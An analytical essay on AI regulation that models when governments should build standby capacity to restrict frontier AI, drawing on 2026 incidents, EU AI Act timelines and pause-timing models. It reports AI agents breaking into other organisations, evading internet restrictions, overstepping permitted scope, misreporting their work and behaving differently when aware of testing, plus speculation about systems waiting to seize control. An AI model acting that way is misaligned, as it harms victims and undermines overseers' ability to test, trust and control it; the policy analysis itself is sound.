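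The second theorem shows that if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later, whatever the company has done in the meantime. This is valuable for a government whose promises companies doubt. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that the same kind of limit still works when slowing down also gives more time to make the technology safer.

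The first theorem relies on the company slowing down when it sees bad news, and its model has only one company. With several, a company that expects a rival to go ahead anyway may continue despite worrying results from its own tests, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* fear. The regulator also has to see how far each company has gone and be able to stop it at the limit. If she receives no reports and can't run tests, she can adjust the limit only in response to published results and what becomes clear over time. An adaptive speed limit is itself a restriction, but adjusting it requires most of the components of standby capacity.

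Koh and Sanguanmoo don't claim that governments need such a limit today. A 2023 open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In hindsight, Koh and Sanguanmoo think this request "seems premature", because more powerful systems have caused no significant harm and further scaling has taught people a great deal.

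The point about scaling is convincing, since nobody in 2023 could have tested the models of 2026. The absence of harm is weaker support. If a council doesn't inspect a doubtful dam and the dam survives the year, the council has learned something about the dam, but not that an inspection would have been a waste. The paper is also dated 2 June 2026, and in July hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The damage was far from catastrophic, but the claim of "no significant harm" is now harder to make without qualification.

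### Paying for a test

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study learning that a government can require. They assume that developers and the public hold different beliefs about how dangerous a system is, and that neither side persuades the other just by stating its view.

Economists usually recommend making a company pay for the harm it does to others. Suppose a developer would earn $10 million by releasing a system that would do $200 million of harm if it proved dangerous. The public puts the chance of danger at 10%, so it expects $20 million of harm and wants the system withheld. The developer puts the chance at 2% and expects to pay $4 million, so it releases the system even though it would be liable for all the harm. The problem gets worse if the harm could exceed everything the company owns.

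The government could charge the developer in advance for the harm the public expects. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this can work for the final release but may lead to too much experimenting beforehand, because an optimistic developer overrates what its trials will find. To correct for this, the government would have to know what the developer really believes, but the developer has an incentive to sound worried if that would lower its charge.

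Their solution is for the regulator to control the test and the decision that follows. It either approves a system at once or orders a trial of a fixed size, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the system or withdraw it. In their model, this achieves the best possible outcome without anyone knowing what the developer thinks. They compare the policy with the "regulatory sandbox" that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2015, where firms try new products on small groups of customers. More than 50 financial regulators have since copied it.

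The model assumes that the regulator can undo a trial release, which is reasonable for a chatbot on a company's own servers but wrong for published weights. It also assumes that a trial with enough participants will reveal something. Guerreiro and colleagues say that testing and approving AI worldwide would need large public investment in computing power and expertise. Those are roughly the most expensive items in a standby budget.

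Better tests can raise w by bringing evidence forward, so that some warnings that would have come too late arrive in time for a prepared government. They can also lower w, because an even earlier warning gives an unprepared government time to build standby capacity. A government that invests only in testing may therefore need less of everything else, but it has to be fairly sure of its tests.

### What the evidence looks like in 2026

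METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes some of the best-known measurements of AI progress. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR has said that its mid-2026 figures are not robust. Tests like these become less informative when models complete nearly every task. If the longest task in a test takes a person a day, the test can't distinguish a model that could do a week's work from one that could do a month's.

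This kind of failure leaves p roughly where it was and makes w harder to estimate. An official who can't tell how fast the models are improving can't tell whether she has two years of notice or two months. A model outgrowing a test ahead of schedule is a sign of fast progress, which suggests that notice will be short, but she can't infer from it how short.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra carried out an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes went ahead after reasoning that the action was outside its permitted scope. The institute noted that the tests left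 out OpenAI's usual safeguards and that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced some of its behaviour.

That awareness could distort the results in either direction. A model might attack because it realises that nothing real is at stake, or behave well because it realises that it is being watched. Suppose that 10% of AI models are dangerous and that a test for them is as accurate as the dam tests were. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise the test and behave well, it catches only 40% of dangerous models instead of 80%. A warning then raises the probability of danger to 31% instead of 47%, and a clean result lowers it to 7% instead of 2%.

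With the costs in the earlier formula, an official who already has the capacity should activate it when the chance that AI needs restricting is above 40%. A warning from the original test can raise her estimate above that threshold, but one from the weakened test can't, so on its own the weakened test would never change her decision and has no value to her. A second warning from an independent test would raise her estimate to 64%. But a dangerous model that recognises one test may well recognise the next, in which case the second warning should raise her estimate by less. Officials who need several warnings also act later, which moves some cases out of w and into the group where nothing helps.

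The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the wider problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on thin evidence, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared, or protection may no longer be possible. The dilemma is worst for a government that can only restrict AI or do nothing. Standby capacity greatly reduces what a government stands to lose by acting on thin evidence, but it doesn't produce the stronger evidence.

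### The model that OpenAI held back

Evidence can change a decision when the decision requires a small enough sacrifice. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons.

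GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to press on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it is hard to keep a model within its limits without making it give up too easily. OpenAI dropped the release but planned to keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

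This is evidence that tests can catch bad behaviour before release, and that a company may act on what they find. It also supports the case for learning by scaling, since OpenAI could discover that this model was more capable and less trustworthy only by building it. But OpenAI gave up only a few weeks' lead on one product. Halting frontier AI would mean giving up far more, so justifying it would take much stronger evidence than two worse scores on a company's own tests.

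The decision also applied only to public release. In LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns*, Jain says OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but sets "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. Mint notes that many of the known security incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. A government that learned only about releases would have missed those incidents.

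OpenAI had a replacement ready within seven weeks. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before its rival Anthropic was due to list on the stock market, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems in September after an agent got round its internet restrictions, and had since cut off the systems' internet access and resumed training. The Russian-language technology site InfoCity, in *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. It adds that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first publicly released model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

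The evidence in September delayed a model without changing the direction of development. That may have been the right response if the new model does behave better. OpenAI set the standard that one model failed and the other passed, and a government without its own testers would have to take the company's word. In the formula, the episode raises p because a more capable model behaved worse, and lowers it because a company stopped voluntarily. The self-improvement rating matters more for w, because AI that speeds up AI research shortens notice.

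### Evidence that divides people

More evidence may not bring people to agree about AI risk. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have all won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Hinton resigned from Google so that he could speak openly about the threat AI may pose to humanity, while LeCun and Sutton regard such fears as overblown.

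New evidence can push reasonable people apart. Suppose two officials both put the chance that a model is dangerous at 30%, and it then attacks a simulated target. Ana thinks 80% of dangerous models would do this and only 10% of safe ones, so she raises her estimate to 77%. Ben thinks a dangerous model would hide its intentions, while a harmless one might play along with an obvious simulation. He expects the attack from 20% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, so he lowers his estimate to 18%. Both calculations are correct, but Ana and Ben disagree about what the test measures, so running it again won't settle their disagreement.

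When evidence divides people like this, the average p may hardly change. The p that matters is that of whoever signs the order, and a change of minister could shift it more than a year of research. Meanwhile, w falls, because notice begins only when the evidence convinces the people who must impose a restriction that it is justified. If Ben is the minister, Ana's early warning gives the government no usable notice.

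Before the results come in, a government could have Ana and Ben agree on a test they both accept, perhaps one that hides the simulation better, and on which result would lead them to act. Agreement is easier to reach while nobody knows which side the result will favour. Guerreiro and colleagues have the regulator choose the test and keep the final decision for much the same reason, so that it doesn't have to win an argument with the developer afterwards.

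### When the disaster is the first warning

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn that the technology is dangerous only when a disaster happens. This is tolerable because half the sectors using the technology can still switch back and the rest of the economy carries on. If AI systems took control away from people, nobody might be able to switch anything back, in which case learning that the danger was real would be worth nothing.

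Some people think smaller accidents would probably come before a disaster. They have in mind accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which alarmed people without ruining anyone. Clumsy systems will probably go on causing such accidents, and each one gives a government a chance to act if the company involved notices and reports it promptly. Pessimists reply that a system capable of taking control would also be capable of waiting until it could succeed. On that view, the small accidents come from systems that aren't the real danger, and fixing those systems might leave everyone too confident.

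This disagreement hardly affects p, because two people can agree that AI is likely to need restricting and still disagree about whether there will be any warning. But it greatly affects w. If the disaster itself is the first clear sign in half of the cases previously counted in w, then w falls from 40% to 20%, and the net value of building standby capacity falls from $7.5 billion to $1.5 billion. Restricting AI at once is then better than building standby capacity when p is above 57%, instead of 69%.

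## How long capacity takes to build, and how much notice there may be

If a warning comes before the disaster, w depends on how long a government takes to build working capacity and how much time is then left to use it. Past cases give a reasonable idea of build time. Notice is much harder to estimate, because the only evidence is a few trends, some conflicting forecasts and the incidents of 2026.

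### Laws

The European Union has the strongest powers so far. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and can test those models itself. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office can also order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. These powers give the EU standby capacity to restrict the release of models, but they would not stop a training run in California.

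The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the Commission's proposal for the AI Act to 21 April 2021, the political agreement to 9 December 2023 and the Act's entry into force to 1 August 2024. Duties for general-purpose models took effect a year later, but the power to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. That was five years and three months after the proposal.

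That figure probably overstates the build time. The Next Web notes that drafting began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and counting from that release gives three years and eight months. Lawmakers also chose to leave two years between entry into force and enforcement. The AI Office made some use of those two years, because companies were already sending it information and discussing compliance with its staff, according to the European Commission. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the office could only engage with companies informally until August 2026.

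According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right if Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on the 26th. It isn't certain that the companies had to answer. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for ignoring them. But they were headed "Simple request for information", and Mondaq also says that nobody has to answer a simple request under the Act's separate rules for AI systems. Even after five years, the extent of the power is still partly an open legal question.

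Other parts of the Act will take longer. The rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses credit, were due in August 2026. The EU has moved them to December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it has moved them to August 2028, more than seven years after the Act was proposed. The amendment that made these changes mostly gave companies more time, and with a deadline approaching it still took eight months from proposal to taking effect. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and The National Law Review reports that it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

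American states have moved faster with lighter laws. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on frontier AI in June 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 doesn't require audits until 2028. Winter and Bullock describe the New York law and a similar one in California as mostly requiring companies to publish safety documents that they already wrote voluntarily. If a law that requires so little takes effect 18 months after the vote, a power to halt training would probably need at least as long in normal times. Congress is slower still, and passed only 27 laws in 2023.

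A law can also be out of date by the time officials need it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock therefore want agencies to decide which models count as frontier models, because agencies can revise a definition much faster than a legislature can. But agency rules are also easier to undo. The Biden administration proposed requiring about five companies to report to the government every few months, and the proposal lapsed after President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

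### Staff

Britain has hired fastest. Its AI Security Institute started in 2023 with £100 million and had around 250 employees by August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, credits a design that let it avoid much of the usual civil service procedure. It can also pay more than most government bodies and hire people of nearly any nationality.

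The EU's AI Office, which opened in 2024, had just over 125 staff in September 2025 and planned to add 35 by the end of that year. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that in 2026 it still had only a little over 140, including about 40 in its safety unit. One member of the European Parliament had asked for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone. The Office hires only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance their nationalities. Its advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000, while engineers at the top AI companies can earn millions. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the job was still empty the following September. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published about 20 months after applications closed, announced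 that an Oxford professor had taken the job.

Britain has more experts than the EU but, unlike the EU, no law for them to enforce. The US has neither at the same scale, and in April 2026 Winter and Bullock were still asking Congress to give the US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a basis in law. Hiring a competent technical staff seems to take about two years under good conditions and three or more under ordinary ones.

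### Technical systems

Nobody has built a system for checking compliance with a worldwide halt to AI development, so no past example shows how long it would take. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two leaders of MIRI, gives no dates and presents its proposals as rough sketches. Its argument that monitoring is possible is still fairly persuasive for the largest sites. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of AI chips uses as much power as a small city, gives off a great deal of heat and is visible to satellites. Inspectors could therefore find it and, once inside, check what the chips were doing.

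Checking chips remotely would require new chips designed for it, which usually take two or three years to design and manufacture. If every AI chip sold after that had the feature, the world's stock doubled every year, and nobody scrapped an old chip, three quarters of all chips would have the feature after two more years. The remaining quarter would be as large as the entire stock when the new chips went on sale, and people could still use it for anything that was possible then. Remote checks would therefore take at least four or five years to cover most chips, and longer to cover enough of them.

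Starting later would make the job harder. Researchers at MIRI think governments could find every relevant site as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips. If the number needed for a given level of performance halves every nine months, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for computer vision, 10,000 chips would be enough after two and a half years. A satellite analyst might well miss a hidden site that size, since the MIRI researchers calculate that it would burn about one tank truck of diesel a day, compared with 20 for a site with 200,000 chips.

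### What a crisis can speed up

Governments can move far faster than this when they are frightened, as the United States did in the bank rescue of 2008. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. Five days later the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets. The House rejected the bill on 29 September, but Congress passed a revised version and President Bush signed it on 3 October. By then Treasury officials were coming to think that buying shares in the banks would work faster. The law was broad enough to allow this, and on 28 October, six weeks after Lehman failed, the Treasury put $115 billion into eight large banks.

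If AI caused a comparable shock, Congress could perhaps pass a law to stop training runs in three weeks instead of several years. But the rescue also relied on thousands of examiners whom the Federal Reserve and other agencies already employed. They had been inspecting these banks for decades and knew what the banks owned and whom to call. The Treasury was also handing out money, which is easier than ordering companies to stop. A government that passed an emergency AI law without engineers or data would have a new law but would otherwise be in the same position as the second country in the opening example.

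Staff also take time to recruit. On 31 July 2026, just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations, the AI Office announced 38 more staff. The Office's hiring takes months, so it must have begun recruiting most of them before the incidents, although the headline of McNeil (2026), *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, presents the announcement as a response to the dangers of AI.

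Three years seems a reasonable guess for building law, staff and basic inspection together in a country that starts with little and feels no emergency. In an emergency it might take one year, with hiring and training causing most of the delay. A worldwide system with remote checks would take longer in either case.

### How fast AI is improving

METR estimated in January 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can handle had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all put the doubling time at about four months. Most of them rely on METR's tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

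To estimate how much notice she will get, an official needs to know both the doubling time and how far AI has to advance between the point where the evidence would convince her and the point where a restriction would no longer help. Suppose the gap is five doublings, which would take models from a day's work to about six weeks' work. Five doublings would last 15 months at 89 days each, 20 months at four months each, and 32 months at the older pace. All three are shorter than a three-year build time and longer than an emergency one. The five doublings are a guess, though, and nobody has shown that danger follows task length in any regular way.

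Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a different measure of the gap. The model starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, the AI Futures Project estimates, this takes a year and a half. In Gan's scenario a company's computing power doubles every six months, and by the end its AI does research ten times as fast as at the start with the same chips. If quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles its speed, Gan's equations give

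1 − 10^(−F) = 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1)

where t is the time in months and F is the share of the distance covered, from 0 to 1.

After a year F is only 0.29. It reaches one half at about 15 months and covers the rest in the next three. An official convinced at the start would have up to 18 months to act, but one convinced when F reached one half would have only about three. Most of this late acceleration comes from AI speeding up its own development. Without the tenfold gain, F would reach one half at about 11 months, leaving about seven months to act. Nobody knows whether Gan's index measures danger correctly, but if AI does speed up AI research, being slow to accept the evidence does more harm than the number of months lost would suggest.

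### Fast and slow forecasts

Some people expect this stage very soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. If the US began today and took as long as the EU did, it would have its powers in early 2032.

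Others expect much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and people with strong forecasting records when AI would outperform a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median forecaster 2047. The philosopher Toby Ord expects an "appreciable slowing" from 2027.

These forecasts conflict less than the dates suggest, since an AI could automate AI research long before it could replace the best lawyers. There are reasons to doubt both the early and the late dates. Clark and OpenAI have a commercial interest in AI, and when Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions in 2026, the agents did all the engineering but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, though, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself says that recent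 test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A government that believed the late dates could sensibly wait some years before building anything. It would lose little by waiting if those dates were right, but if they were wrong, the capacity would probably be ready too late to serve its purpose.

### How late governments hear

Officials can't act on evidence until they see it, and in 2026 it often reached them late. On 18 June OpenAI's agents got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the Australian government received a report of it 84 days later, on 10 September. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that went back to April. Better monitoring shortens the time a company takes to notice such incidents, and a legal duty to report shortens the time it then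 takes to tell anyone.

The Hugging Face break-in became public much faster, partly because the victim noticed. It took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. On 18 August, 38 days after the break-in began, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The break-in happened three weeks before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. "We got lucky this time," Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told The Next Web.

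The AI Office's next steps are the best evidence of how long it takes to use powers already in place. It sent its first requests six weeks after the break-in began. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that they had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). By 17 October there were reports of an investigation, but Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, writes that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Three months after the break-in, an office with staff, legal powers and public attention was still gathering information. That may have been the right pace for an incident that hurt few people, and a clearer danger would presumably speed things up. Still, governments have little experience to support the assumption that they could activate their capacity in days.

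### The chance that only ready capacity is in time

These estimates give a rough picture of w, which the table below illustrates using partly invented inputs. The table assumes that building the capacity takes three years, that activating it takes three months, and that there is no usable warning in 40% of the cases where AI needs restricting. In the rest, notice is equally likely to be any length up to a maximum of 15 years if AI progress is slow, four years if it is moderate and six months if it is fast. The last column, in billions of dollars, uses the earlier formula with a 10% chance that AI will need restricting.

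| AI progress | Enough notice to build after the warning | Only ready capacity is in time (w) | Too late for either | Net value of building now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 48% | 11% | 41% | −1.2 |
| Middling | 15% | 41% | 44% | 7.9 |
| Fast | 0% | 30% | 70% | 4.5 |

In the middling row, for example, notice falls between three months and three years in 33 of the 48 possible months, which is 69% of the cases with a warning, or 41% of all cases.

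Standby capacity is worth most when AI progresses at a moderate pace. With slow progress, a government can usually wait for the warning and then build. With fast progress, it can never build in time, but even ready capacity is too slow in more than half of cases. If the longest possible notice is four months instead of six, w drops to 15% and the capacity only just covers its cost. If it is under three months, w is zero and ready capacity is useless.

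The two assumed times matter about as much as the pace of AI. If building takes five years, as it did for the EU's powers, w in the slow row rises to 19% and building now gains 1.2 instead of losing 1.2. If an emergency could cut building to one year, w in the middling row would fall to about 11% and building now would lose 1.1. So if the speed of 2008 would carry over to AI, there is a fair argument for waiting when progress is middling, but not when it is fast, because even one year is then too long.

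Faster activation matters most in the fast row. If officials could act within one month instead of three, w would rise from 30% to 50% in that row, which adds 6 to the value of building now. In the middling row, the same change adds less than 1. If a government expects fast progress but builds an agency that needs three months to reach a decision, the capacity it pays for will usually come too late.

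## What a restriction would be worth if it were used

Being able to act within a month doesn't help if the restriction makes nobody safer. In the formula, the value of using a restriction depends on D, the loss avoided minus the restriction's own cost, and e, its chance of success. The base example set D at $1,000 billion and e at 30%.

Emptying a reservoir removes the danger from a bad dam, but a restriction on AI mostly gives people time to reduce the danger, so D depends on how they use that time. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $30 trillion and a one-year halt $200 billion. If a year of safety research lowers the chance of the catastrophe by four percentage points, the halt avoids an expected loss of $1,200 billion and D is 1,000, as in the example. If the research lowers the chance by only half a point, the halt avoids $150 billion and D is −50. In that case the official should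 leave her capacity unused, even though the danger is real.

### What a year of delay has to achieve

Money is a poor measure when the loss might include everyone's life, so Carlsmith compares risks with other risks. While people wait for advanced AI, they keep dying of other causes, and civilisation stays exposed to engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The average person's yearly risk of death is about 0.75%. Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophes that don't involve AI, or roughly 10% over a century.

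Suppose safe superintelligence would remove both risks completely. Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the year's other losses. Carlsmith puts those losses at between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily lower the risk by that much each year for some years, though maybe not for decades.

The range is wide because people count the losses differently. Someone who cares only about people alive today should require about 0.75 points a year, while someone who cares mainly about whether humanity has a future should require only about 0.1. The requirement also falls as AI gets more dangerous, because delay causes a death only if AI would have prevented it. If AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, the 0.75-point requirement falls to about 0.4.

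The condition depends on how fast the risk is falling, and a high risk isn't enough to meet it. If research can't reduce a 30% risk at all, a delay achieves nothing, and the choice is between building the system and never building it. By Carlsmith's figures, once the risk from AI is below 0.1%, even removing it entirely wouldn't justify another year of delay. He therefore criticises advocates who would keep a restriction in place until someone produces a formal proof of safety.

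Other losses may also change during the delay. Waiting does less harm if weaker AI tools improve medicine, and more if they make biological attacks easier and defences don't keep up. Carlsmith gives the second possibility as one argument for pausing early if people are going to pause at all.

### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom works out how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without it. With superintelligence, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give them about 1,400 years on average.

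If the only choices were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, compared with 40 without superintelligence. The 97% cut-off depends on the huge gain in lifespan and on treating 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 33%.

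Waiting can also make the launch safer. The table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in a model where safety research cuts the remaining risk by a fixed proportion each year.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
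| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of these delays are short. When research lowers the risk quickly, it is soon low enough to go ahead, and when research hardly lowers it, waiting mostly means more deaths from other causes. Delays are longest when research lowers the risk at a moderate pace.

But the results are very sensitive to the death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year, the constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years of life. Carlsmith suspects that this is too high, and for a short delay he seems to be right, because only about 0.75% of people will die in the coming year. The rate for people alive today will rise as they age, so 0.75% is too low for a long delay. The next table applies Bostrom's basic model to a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, using each of these rates and then Carlsmith's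 0.1% for civilisation as a whole.

| Yearly loss from waiting | Best delay | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | 8 months | 19% |
| 0.75% (current death rate) | 11 years | 6% |
| 0.1% (non-AI existential catastrophe) | 29 years | 1% |

The last row addresses the main objection to Bostrom's analysis, that it leaves out future people. Carlsmith calls ignoring them in this context "a morally glaring omission". Bostrom left them out deliberately. He had planned a separate analysis that would count them but set it aside to keep the paper from growing, and he says that other factors matter to the overall decision. Counting future generations doesn't justify waiting for zero risk, however. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, from 2021, treats the same trade-off for humanity as a whole, and Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent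 could be a rational gamble.

Bostrom's later models are more relevant to standby capacity. They assume that safety research speeds up once people have the dangerous system itself to study. For example, the research might cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and then more slowly. For a risk that starts at 50%, the best pause once the system exists is between four and sixteen months in seven of his eight scenarios, and about four years in the other.

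He then adds safety tests, which a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan becomes a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed launch date. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raise the risk. The power to impose a restriction should therefore be worth more to a government that can end it when the evidence improves than to one that must fix its length in advance.

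### How much safety the time produces

All these results depend on how quickly research reduces the risk, and nobody has measured that. Gan treats it as the central unknown. In the 18-month scenario from the previous section, a company begins with half of its computing power in research on stronger models, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The danger at any moment is:

λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

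λ (lambda) is the hazard, roughly the chance of catastrophe per month while that chance is small. h is the state hazard, the monthly danger of having a model as capable as the current one. k is the step hazard, the danger of each further gain in capability, and speed is how fast the company makes those gains. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to it halves both kinds of danger, for the current model and every later one.

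Slowing down without learning anything is harmful in this model. The company spends longer with each dangerous model, which increases the total state hazard, and it still takes every step, so the total step hazard doesn't fall. Gan considers a rule that cuts research on stronger models to 7.7% of computing power, which stretches the 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making companies use 21-month-old models for their research raises it by 16.8 points, mainly by lengthening the most dangerous final stage.

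A complete pause can help a little even if nobody learns anything. The company's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so it spends less time in each dangerous stage afterwards. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, but one that begins after about month 13 raises it. This result assumes that a step is no more dangerous when the company takes it quickly. People who worry that a pause would end in a sudden jump in capabilities reject this assumption.

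When safety research does work, pausing early helps much more. In Gan's main case, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later danger. A year's pause at the start, with the computing power for stronger models moved into safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. An extra month of pause helps less the later it comes, and from about month 17 of 18 it does more harm than good, because the model is already dangerous to keep running and there is little later danger left to reduce. Notice ends around then in this scenario, about a month before the company reaches the final stage.

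An early pause isn't always best. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what people learn from early models doesn't carry over to the final ones, the best time to start a year-long pause is month 9. But waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%.

### A ceiling and a deadline

Regulators might want to promise both that the danger will never exceed a monthly limit and that the country won't fall behind a rival. The AI Futures Project has suggested a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month, and estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. Gan's version sets the limit at about 1.6% per company, or 4.9% for three companies together, and lets each stage of development arrive at most 12 months late.

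The final model's state hazard, before any protection, is about 57 times this ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. In Gan's main case, each halving takes just under three months if all computing power goes to safety research, so the full reduction takes at least 17 months. The deadline allows 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the main case, 30 months isn't enough, and no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

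Gan proposes a plan that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the main case. For a year the company does only safety research while its computing power quadruples. It then follows its original development path, which now takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and puts the rest into safety research. The table shows how the promises depend on the lowest productivity the regulator has to allow for, as a share of the main case.

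| Lowest possible productivity | Can a regulator keep both promises? | Customer services lost over five years | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No | – | – |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | – | – |
| 69% | Yes | 13% | 8% |
| 100% | Yes | 4.1% | 8% |

The plan in the 69% row leaves an 8% risk, compared with 75% at full speed in the main case, but gives up 13% of five years' services. Customers would also get nothing for the first two and a half years. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the main case, a milder plan with seven and a half months of safety research is enough and gives up 4.1%. Good evidence about how well safety research works would therefore be valuable even if it didn't change anyone's estimate of the danger. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, by contrast, the evidence tells regulators how dangerous the technology is.

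Gan built the scenario on the AI Futures Project's judgments, including the 18 months, the 75% and the year's lead. Gan also set the productivity of safety research to match the project's view that a strict safety regime, which Gan represents as a year's pause, would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. The scenario therefore shows only what follows if those judgments are roughly right, and its figures are neither forecasts nor evidence that a pause would work.

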